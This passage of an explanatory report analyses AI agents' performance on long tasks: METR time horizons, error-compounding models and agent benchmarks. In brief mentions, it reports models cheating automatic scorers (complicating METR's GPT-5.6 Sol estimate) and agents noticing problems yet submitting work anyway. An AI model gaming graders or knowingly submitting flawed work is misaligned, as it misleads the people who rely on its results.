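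Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. An automatic scorer can grade thousands of runs, but human graders have to read every design and may disagree about it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative evaluations, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

METR has also tried measuring ability in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. METR used a public competition in which contributors try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of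 work for each further 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Six models then worked on the problem with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At the human rate, $3,300 of work would improve the speed by about 1.3% and $10,000 by about 4%, so even the best agents did much worse than people at the largest budget.

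These results fit a pattern from METR's earlier tests, in which agents often beat people on cheap, simple tasks and fell behind as budgets grew. The cost of human work is very uncertain, though, because it comes from interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates. The measure is better than a pass mark for studying adaptation because it shows how much the agent gains from each additional dollar, and an agent that ignored its failed experiments would probably stop gaining early.

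### How good are the human times?

Adding longer tasks has weakened the human baselines. In the original suite, METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks lasting at least eight hours. In TH1.1, it had timed people on 5 of 31 and estimated the rest. METR acknowledges this weakness, which is hard to fix because three attempts at a 40-hour task would take three weeks of skilled work, and some would fail.

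Witkin argues that the timings METR does have come from too small and unusual a group to generalise to all software engineers. About three people attempted each task, and METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, which may have encouraged them to take longer and so inflated both the human times and the models' horizons.

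METR paid engineers by the hour, plus a bonus for success and another for being the fastest. Suppose the hourly rate is $75 and the average time on a task is four hours. An engineer who succeeds in six hours earns $450 plus a success bonus of $150, for a total of $600. The fastest engineer, who takes three hours, earns $225 plus the same $150 and a $300 speed bonus, for a total of $675. So an engineer who could be the fastest had a good reason to hurry, but one with no chance of the speed bonus could still earn more by working slowly.

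Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If every task takes half as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon halves, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recomputed METR's results with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

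ErnestScribbler also found an error that makes the models' horizons too short. METR estimates a task's length by averaging only the successful human attempts. If two engineers finish a task in three and five hours and another gives up after ten, METR records about four hours, although the task is evidently harder than that. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This offsets some of the inflation that worries Witkin, though nobody knows how much.

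If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, the times it recorded would be too short, especially for the longest tasks. METR would then underestimate recent models' horizons, and true growth would be faster than the graph suggests. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and asked METR for it.

The curve also depends on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption by fitting a flexible function that converts human time into difficulty for models, using results from 228 tasks and 26 models. The function was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold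 increases.

GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, so most of the increase between them lies in the flat region. Part of that rapid growth may reflect how much easier it is to extend the horizon there. This doesn't explain the increase from one hour to five between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which lies where METR's assumption fits well.

### How far the tasks resemble real work

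METR's original paper lists five ways its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes them all. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. No task involves other autonomous agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource. Very few penalize a single mistake. The environment usually doesn't change much unless the agent acts on it.

Each difference removes something an agent would face in the lamp shop. A rival shop could cut its prices, for example, and every lamp the agent buys uses money it can't spend on advertising. Ordering 4,000 lamps instead of 40 could end the business, whereas a programmer who breaks some code can usually restore the earlier version. METR left out unforgiving tasks partly to save money, because people fail them more often, so each successful timing costs more.

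TH1.1 probably shares most of these features, since all of its additions came from HCAST. The tasks in the November 2026 report partly address the complaint about automatic scoring, because METR's researchers scored the evaluation designs by hand. Models can also sometimes pass automatic scoring by cheating, which complicated METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR also tried to measure how much realism matters by scoring every task that takes a person at least a minute on 16 "messiness factors" it had defined. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. He thinks this should have been the main result, because those tasks most resemble real software work.

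The 30% figure is a good reason to be cautious about using the horizon to forecast performance in ordinary jobs. Success rates on companies' own work also call for caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 46% on research tasks of two to four hours. But the 30% comes from models released by early 2025, when the longest horizons were about an hour. Messier tasks may also take longer, which would partly explain the low score. To isolate the effect of messiness, METR would need to compare tasks that take people equally long and differ only in how messy they are.

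Witkin's complaint about public tasks is more relevant to adaptation, because a model that remembers a solution can write it out without responding to anything that happens along the way. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 task families in METR's original suite to the HCAST records. Eleven of those consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks whose solutions weren't public.

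### What a long horizon implies about adaptation

Some long tasks, like copying customer records, are routine and need no adaptation. Others take people a long time because they have to learn something first. An engineer might spend seven hours learning an unfamiliar programming library and one hour using it. A model that learned the library's documentation in training can skip most of those seven hours, so its success on the eight-hour task may reflect knowledge it had before the run began.

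Such tasks could be common. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the specific field could be much faster, by an estimated factor of up to ten. The difference is largely the time the less specialised person spends learning the problem. Chollet's objection to measuring skill alone applies here, because a success counts the same towards a horizon whether the agent worked something out during the run or already knew it.

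Long horizons do involve some adaptation. Software work provides plenty of feedback: when a program fails, the agent reads the error message and uses it to decide what to try next. An agent that couldn't do this would have to write hours' worth of code correctly on the first attempt. A 12-hour horizon is therefore decent evidence that an agent can respond to quick, clear feedback in an environment that stays the same. Aampe grants that language models can handle those conditions.

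METR's suite does well on length, the first of the four questions for a benchmark. Its tasks run from seconds to many hours, and an agent usually has to perform well over many steps to complete a long one. But a single mistake ruins few of the tasks, so an agent can often go back and repair an early error. This makes a long task more forgiving than one would expect from the time it takes a human.

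A plan fixed at the start would fail on many of METR's tasks, but usually only because the agent has to read the files first. METR describes its environments as largely static, meaning that they rarely change unless the agent changes them. No supplier raises its price partway through a task, for example, and an agent that understands the situation after an hour can usually rely on that understanding until the end.

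The time horizon does not measure learning separately, but a non-adaptive baseline would help to do so. METR could ask the model being tested to write a complete script of actions from the task description alone, run the script without showing the model any results, and compute a second horizon from its successes. If the model's horizon were five hours with feedback and four hours without it, most of the five hours would come from prior knowledge. If the horizon without feedback were only ten minutes, nearly all of the five hours would come from responding to feedback.

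The suite also wasn't designed to increase environmental complexity in steps. METR's messiness scores describe differences between existing tasks, which also differ in length, subject and familiarity to models. METR could take one four-hour task and create versions in which a requirement changes halfway through, or in which test results arrive an hour late. It would need to time people on each version, because the changes would slow them down too. If the model's success rate fell much further than we would expect from the extra human time, that would be evidence for Aampe's claim.

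## How errors add up over many steps

METR's curve shows how far success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the run. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ.

At p = 0.99, the agent completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H that an agent completes at a given success rate s:

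H = ln s / ln p.

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p = 0.99, independently of the other steps, its probability s of completing the whole task falls to 0.5 after about 69 steps. Raising p to 0.999 extends this half-life to about 693 steps, although a single-step benchmark would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. A small improvement on short tasks can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

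### What repair changes

Few real errors ruin a run at once. If the agent in the lamp shop orders 400 lamps instead of 40, it can read the confirmation and cancel the order. To include this, let e be the probability that an agent goes off course at each step, and r the probability that an agent already off course gets back on. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so the share of time on course times e equals the share of time off course times r. This gives

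share of time on course = r / (e + r).

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the agent takes five steps on average to repair an error. As the run gets longer, its chance of being on course levels off at about 95% instead of falling towards zero.

| Error rate per step | Repair rate per step | On course after 100 steps | On course in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 68% | 67% |
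| 0.01 | 0.2 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 29% | 29% |

The repair rate depends on how soon the agent finds out about an error. If the effect of an advert takes a week to appear in the sales figures, the agent can't fix a bad advert the next day. Frequent changes raise the error rate, because a price that was correct yesterday can be wrong today. Aampe expects language models to fail under these conditions, but the conditions would affect a human shopkeeper's error and repair rates in the same way.

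Some errors are permanent, such as an order large enough to bankrupt the shop. If the error rate is 0.01 per step, the repair rate is 0.2 per step, and one error in ten is permanent, the agent's chance of being on course falls below 50% after about 680 steps. On very long runs, a few permanent errors can matter more than many repairable ones.

Repair is a form of adaptation, because it depends on feedback. An open-loop policy could get back on course only by luck. But repair can be as simple as a harness retrying every page that fails to load, without reporting the failure to the model. Chen and colleagues accordingly treat recovery from failed actions as part of "execution control", which they separate from planning and memory.

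### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the no-repair formula to METR's results, replacing steps with minutes of human time. He proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

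If an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, as in Ord's half-life model, it can be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of it. Ord found that the half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

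People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant half-life predicts. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the data combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

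The constant-risk prediction for the 80% horizon was fairly accurate at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The prediction was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was 289 minutes, which would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon.

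In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis. He now thought that the risk of failure falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes an analysis behind this view, which fitted the curve

P = exp(−(t/c)^κ).

Here c sets the scale, and κ determines how risk changes over time. Risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. The analysis put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, which corresponds to ratios between 0.15 and 0.28. For people, κ was about 0.37.

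But the risk on each task could be constant even if the overall curve suggests that it falls. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks, perhaps because they use an obscure programming language, and a half-life of 10 hours on the other 70%. Its success rate across all the tasks is

P = 0.3 × 2^(−t/20) + 0.7 × 2^(−t/600),

with t in minutes. The 80% horizon is 26 minutes and the 50% horizon is 291 minutes, almost the same as for Opus 4.5. Failures on the hard tasks pull success down quickly at first. By two hours, the agent fails nearly all of these, so any further decline comes from the easier tasks and is much slower. The agent doesn't become more reliable as it works on any single task.

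Zhao proves that this problem is general. If a curve has the shape METR uses and its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, it could have come from either a mixture of tasks with constant risk or tasks on which the risk rises. In Zhao's fits, 19 of 20 models on TH1.1 met this condition.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, the share of one-hour tasks that an agent passes on both of two attempts should equal its success rate on similar two-hour tasks. A higher share would suggest that the risk rises during a task, and a lower share that it falls. This comparison assumes the same mix of easy and hard tasks at both lengths.

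Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no clear case of falling risk. The results pointed to rising risk for all five leading models on the original suite and for nine of ten on TH1.1, but for none of those ten when Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks that METR had timed people on. Longer tasks might also be harder per minute of human time, which would produce the same pattern in these data. The analysis is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. The results give reason to doubt that risk falls, but they don't establish that it rises. Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

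### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues controlled length in this way with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" stood for 17 and "chair" for −5, the correct total would be 17 after "apple" and 12 after "chair".

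All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

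The growing length of a conversation might itself confuse a model. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect with an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors increased. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue text may continue a pattern of mistakes.

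This effect counteracts repair. The formula for time on course holds e constant after an error, but a self-conditioning model becomes more likely to make another.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, didn't show self-conditioning. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may explain the result. Reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task rather than likely text, may also explain it. Showing non-thinking models only the most recent turns reduced self-conditioning too, but that works only when a task doesn't depend on older information. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the extra checking filled up their context windows.

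Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions leading models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The results were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the no-repair formula, GPT-5 has a step accuracy of 99.99% and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points lets GPT-5 do about five times as many additions.

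These models date from 2025. The task doesn't tell the model whether its total is right, so it tests whether the model stays accurate more than whether it adapts. Sinha and colleagues also found some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read notes on failed runs and estimated that errors resembling it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). But an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as not knowing what else to try.

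*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separately tested whether models could recognise records they had seen before, process the current record and keep a count. Recognition errors became more common over time, but the models made no counting errors. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, however, counting failed in every repetition. Reminders didn't reliably help either. After Serval began repeating the rules before each step, recognition errors appeared within 25 steps every time.

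In this experiment, the risk of recognition errors fell as the Qwen3 models increased in size from 8 billion to 14 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models behind leading agents are much larger, so these results can't show how often those agents make such errors.

### Longer versions of realistic tasks

Wang and colleagues tested agents on longer versions of more realistic tasks in their benchmark HORIZON, which covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly to compare GPT-5-mini with Claude 4 Sonnet. In every domain, success rates held steady or declined gradually at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after small extensions on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks.

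Wang and colleagues give exact figures for the robot tasks, in which an agent moves coloured cubes.

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second level | 41% | 26% |
| Third level | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

If each level added one subtask as hard as the original, and errors were independent, GPT-5-mini would have scored about 86%, 79% and 74% on the longer versions. Its actual scores fell much faster. However, the samples were small. The actual scores are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine tasks with three runs each.

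The robot agents also had no chance to correct errors. They used open-loop policies, meaning that they wrote a complete plan and the simulator executed it without showing them the results. A cube that slipped could therefore ruin the rest of the run. The scores measure planning without feedback, and a fair test of adaptation would let the agent look at the cubes after each move.

Web agents saw the results of their actions but didn't always use them. In one run, an agent left a working shop page for an address that produced an error page, noted the error, and then tried the same address twice more. It failed even though the feedback was quick and clear, conditions that Aampe thinks language models can handle.

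Part of the decline on web and operating-system tasks may have occurred because Wang and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-5-mini had succeeded in every baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so scores would have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even without the extra length.

A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. Wang and colleagues group four of these as problems during the run: trouble with the environment, misunderstood instructions, bad planning and the build-up of earlier errors. These four made up 72.5% of failures. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions.

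These totals, including the 72.5%, combine failures to adapt with other mistakes. An agent fails to adapt if it keeps using a database's old column names after someone has changed them. Misreading "except my files" at the start is a different kind of mistake, and later feedback may never reveal it.

The labels are also uncertain. Two experts checked 40 failures, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the language model and one human was 0.84. Wang and colleagues conclude that better models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their experiment does little to support this, because they compared one model from each company rather than successive generations of the same company's models.

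### Failures across 27 papers

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks from 2023 to 2026. It sorts the problems into six groups: wrong use of tools, planning failures, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions and flawed measurement. It is a narrative review and doesn't recheck the underlying figures.

One of the main findings from benchmarks for long-running agents is that an agent can do well on the parts of a task but fail at the whole. On TravelPlanner, which asks for itineraries that satisfy many requirements at once, GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual requirements much more often. Multiplying the success rates for individual requirements can alone produce a gap this large. If an agent had a 60% chance of meeting each of ten requirements,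 independent of the others, it would meet all ten in about 0.6% of plans.

Later reasoning models reached about 10%. Adding external programs to check and criticise their plans raised the best result to about 65%, because these programs gave the models the feedback they needed to find and repair their errors. However, the model and harness produced this gain together, and many goals are harder to check than a travel budget.

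Another group of web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when researchers placed the same tasks in a longer history. The agents still had the information they needed, but many lost track of the goal or got stuck repeating actions. On long programming tasks, agents similarly reread files they had already processed and repeated commands that had failed.

Albayaydh and colleagues connect such results to a "no-recovery bottleneck", which is agents' limited ability to detect and undo an early error. An agent that makes errors at a constant rate and never repairs them follows Ord's half-life curve exactly, so this bottleneck alone doesn't make success fall faster than it would under constant risk, although they suggest it does. Success falls faster only if the risk rises during the run, as it would with self-conditioning or when an agent gradually forgets its instructions.

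They also report progress, especially on single tool calls, short web tasks and well-specified coding. On WebArena, the best score rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months, compared with about 78% for people. According to the review, METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from errors. If so, language models have become better at recovering from errors on the kind of software tasks METR uses, and it would be out of date to claim that they consistently fail to recover in general.

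Counting failures can't show how well agents fix their errors, because an error that an agent fixes may not affect the final score. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which classifies 1,196 failure episodes from the software site GitHub, leaves deliberate failure injection to future work. In the lamp shop, a tester could change an order from 40 lamps to 400 on day 5 and record how long the agent takes to correct it. Inserting the same error on day 25 of other runs would show whether the agent takes longer to fix errors as its history grows.

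## Long computer and office tasks, with and without changes midway

Mistakes in office work can be harder to notice than bugs that stop a program from running. An agent filing an expense claim has to copy figures between email, a bank's website and a form, and it may get no sign that one is wrong. Several recent benchmarks test long tasks like this. In most of them, only the agent changes anything important, but others introduce new instructions, delayed flights or a typhoon while the agent works.

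### Building software for a simulated client

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) groups 138 tasks into 32 scenarios, most of them about software. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku and adds features to it over five tasks, so a bad design in the first task can cause trouble in the fifth. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls (actions such as running a command or editing a file) and a million tokens. The models averaged between 18 and 84 minutes per scenario.

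Each task has a list of criteria, and the score reflects how many the agent's work meets. When the answer is definite, a program checks it. For games and web pages, a script operates the finished product and records the screen. One language model grades the code, another grades the recording, and the task's score is the average of the two. On a sample of 50 tasks, the models' grades agreed closely with those of human experts (0.93 out of 1).

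In a third role, a language model simulates the human client. If the work scores below 60%, the simulated client lists each criterion the work failed and why, and the agent tries again.

Closed models, which developers offer only through their own services, averaged 48.4%, compared with 32.1% for open models, which anyone can download. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 56.5%. The scores measure criteria met rather than tasks finished. All of these models date from 2025.

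The effect of the client's comments is more relevant to adaptation. GPT-5.2 passed 28.1% within one round of feedback and 53.1% within two. The published rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that it passed 9 and then 17 of the 32 scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro also started at 9 but reached only 12, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 3. Some models seem to use criticism much better than others. But Li and colleagues did not test agents that tried again without comments, so luck may explain part of the gains. The comments were also unusually helpful because they came straight from the marking scheme, whereas a real client might say only that the game feels slow.

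Scores also depended on the harness. On ten scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 50.8% with the researchers' own harness and 71.3% with Anthropic's. This 20.5-point difference is larger than the 16.3-point difference between the average closed model and the average open one.

### Full completion and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) gives an agent 108 tasks on a desktop computer, which it sees through screenshots. To complete an expense claim, for example, the agent reads the company's policy, matches receipts to bank charges, finds an employee number in an old report and fills in a form on an outdated website. The median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task.

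A checker looks for about 27 separate results in each task. Full completion requires all of them to be correct, while partial credit counts each correct one. At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% partial credit, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% partial credit but fully completed only 13% of the tasks.

If an agent had the same independent chance of passing each of 27 checks, it would need to pass 94% of them to complete 20.6% of the tasks. Opus 4.8 completed that share of tasks with far less partial credit, so its errors must be concentrated in some tasks while it finished others without errors.

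Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that would take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

Length explains only part of the difficulty. Of the tasks that would take a person under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that agents averaged less than 30% partial credit on each. Some of these tasks need quick reactions. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it easily, but an agent clicks where it was in the last screenshot.

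Agents also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. Since even the best agent left about four in five tasks unfinished, this more likely means that agents overlooked their errors or didn't act on them than that they made few. *OSWorld 2.0* describes agents that noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

OpenAI later reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This score includes partial credit, so it is comparable to the launch figure of 54.8%, not to the 20.6% full-completion rate, and the gain is about 18 points. Astra's full-completion rate could be anywhere from zero, if it got 72.6% of the way through every task, to 72.6%, if it finished that share and got nothing right in the rest. Without that rate, the improvement over 20.6% can't be calculated.

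Even scores of the same kind are comparable only under the same test conditions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both kinds for OSWorld 2.0, but its agents can run text commands directly as well as click and type. It also uses Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge and the simulated user, whereas XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A more lenient judge or a more forthcoming user could raise the same agent's score. The judge's effect should be small, because programs determine almost 90% of the total score.

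### Newer models on shorter tasks

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on recent models tested under one set of rules. In November 2026, it reported results for nine models on 300 tasks, with 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. A task counts as solved only if the final state is right, so a document that looks finished on the screen fails if the agent did not save it.

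| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |

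Of the AI agents, Opus 5.5 has the highest average across the seven rows, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. This average gives the 12 combined tasks as much weight as the 48 tasks on any single platform. When every task counts equally, Opus 5.5 and Astra are practically tied, with 200 and 201 tasks solved.

Astra beat people on Linux, Android and the web, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models consistently fall short. It scored low on macOS and iOS, but people found the platforms about equally difficult, so those scores don't look like a general inability to handle long tasks. The models may have had less practice with Apple's menus and picker wheels, and they evidently didn't make up for it by learning during the run.

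Shen and colleagues call the tasks in OS-Omni long because people needed 68 steps on average, over four times as many as in the original OSWorld. But people took only 201 seconds, or about three seconds per step. METR measures a task's length by the time people take to complete it, and by that measure the median task in OSWorld 2.0 is nearly thirty times as long as a task in OS-Omni.

The agents still lost track of what they had done. One submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another. The harness may have contributed to these errors, because it showed the model only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. A model that copied an account number ten steps earlier could easily lose it.

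People with basic computer skills failed almost a quarter of these three-minute tasks when they saw them for the first time. Many would probably fail OSWorld 2.0's strict test too, since it requires more than an hour's work without an error in the result. A completion rate of 20.6% leaves most tasks unfinished, but it doesn't by itself show how far agents are behind people.

### Changes while the agent works

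Ten of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks change partway through. In one, the agent processes purchase orders while messages arrive in a team chat. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the workbook, an error that has little to do with the changes. Opus 4.7 missed a colleague's approval, possibly because it overlooked a message.

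On these ten tasks, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each earned about 45% partial credit, compared with about 49% on all tasks. The difference is too small to mean much in a sample of ten. An agent can also earn partial credit for the parts of a task that never change.

Three other benchmarks focus on new information. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone on which events continue while the agent thinks. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a household problem and hides most of the restrictions on how to solve it. *VibeLifeBench* (Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, 2026) tests personal assistants over several simulated weeks.

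| Benchmark | What changes | Whether the agent is told | What the score rewards | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | Messages arrive, tools fail, deadlines pass | Yes, for high-priority events | Taking the required actions in time | 42% (GPT-5) |
| AdaPlanBench | Only what the agent knows | Yes, after a plan breaks a restriction | A good plan that breaks none | 67.75% (GPT-5) |
| VibeLifeBench | Bookings, prices, weather, rules | Not for about a fifth of events | A weighted share of checks | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5) |

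Gaia2 has seven kinds of task, one of which targets adaptability. In one example, the user is going to view a property with a friend, and the agent must update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. The agent can't know in advance whether the friend will reply, so it can't follow a fixed list of actions. But the user has already explained how to handle a reply, which makes this easier than working out a new plan.

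To score a run, a verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference list. It ignores actions that only read information. The verifier also checks the order of dependent actions and their timing. It agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs.

GPT-5 had the highest overall score on Gaia2, at 42%, but it failed on time-sensitive tasks. The simulated clock runs while a model generates text, so a model that reasons slowly can take the correct action too late. The 42% also covers searching, asking for clarification and other abilities, so it doesn't measure adaptation alone. The results are also old, since Gaia2 first appeared in September 2025 with *ARE* (2025), the paper on its underlying software.

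### Restrictions that come to light

In AdaPlanBench, the agent gradually learns more about a world that doesn't change. Suppose the agent has to remove wrinkles from a suit and suggests ironing it. The simulated user replies that there is no iron at home. The agent might suggest another hot appliance and then learn that the user is worried about tools that generate high heat. This continues until a plan breaks no restrictions, the agent runs out of turns, or the agent goes two turns in a row without running into a new restriction.

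Liu and colleagues built the restrictions from the tools that other models chose for the same problem, so a fixed first plan would rarely succeed, and models usually need feedback to find an acceptable one. At the middle of three difficulty levels, where each problem has about 41 restrictions, most models found an acceptable plan more than 70% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 91% of the time.

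But a panel of language models must also judge the plan feasible, physically plausible, effective and safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed both tests in only 35% of attempts, compared with 67.75% for GPT-5. Gemini used the feedback to avoid restrictions at least as well as GPT-5 did, but often proposed plans that wouldn't remove the wrinkles. The headline score counts this as a failure of adaptive planning, although much of the weakness is in planning rather than adapting.

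Liu and colleagues found a clearer problem with adaptation in another experiment. When a plan failed the panel's ratings, they told the model which ratings were too low and let it revise the plan. Overall success rose by about 10%, but the share of plans that met every restriction fell by roughly 20% for two closed models and 40% for two open ones. The models tended to fix the reported fault but break a restriction that the earlier plan had met.

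Success also fell as the number of restrictions per problem rose from about 21 to 41 to 80. This is close to the controlled increase in complexity needed to test Aampe's claim. However, a good plan is harder to find under 80 restrictions even for an agent that knows them all from the start. Liu and colleagues could separate this difficulty from the effect of revealing restrictions one at a time by giving another group of agents the full list at the start. If that group did much better, the difference would show how large the effect is.

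### A family trip and a typhoon

VibeLifeBench has 200 tasks, which span a median of 29 simulated days. The agent works with 22 simulated services, such as email, banking and flight booking. Some events reach the agent as messages, but about seven per task change the simulated world without any message, and the agent discovers them only if it rechecks something.

One task begins on 17 April, when Li Wei, a product manager in Shanghai, asks her assistant to plan a 20-day trip to Japan with her parents. They want to visit Tokyo, Hakone, Kyoto, Osaka and Nara for at most 60,000 yuan. According to the assistant's files, her father needs insulin and her mother's passport expires too soon to meet the entry rules.

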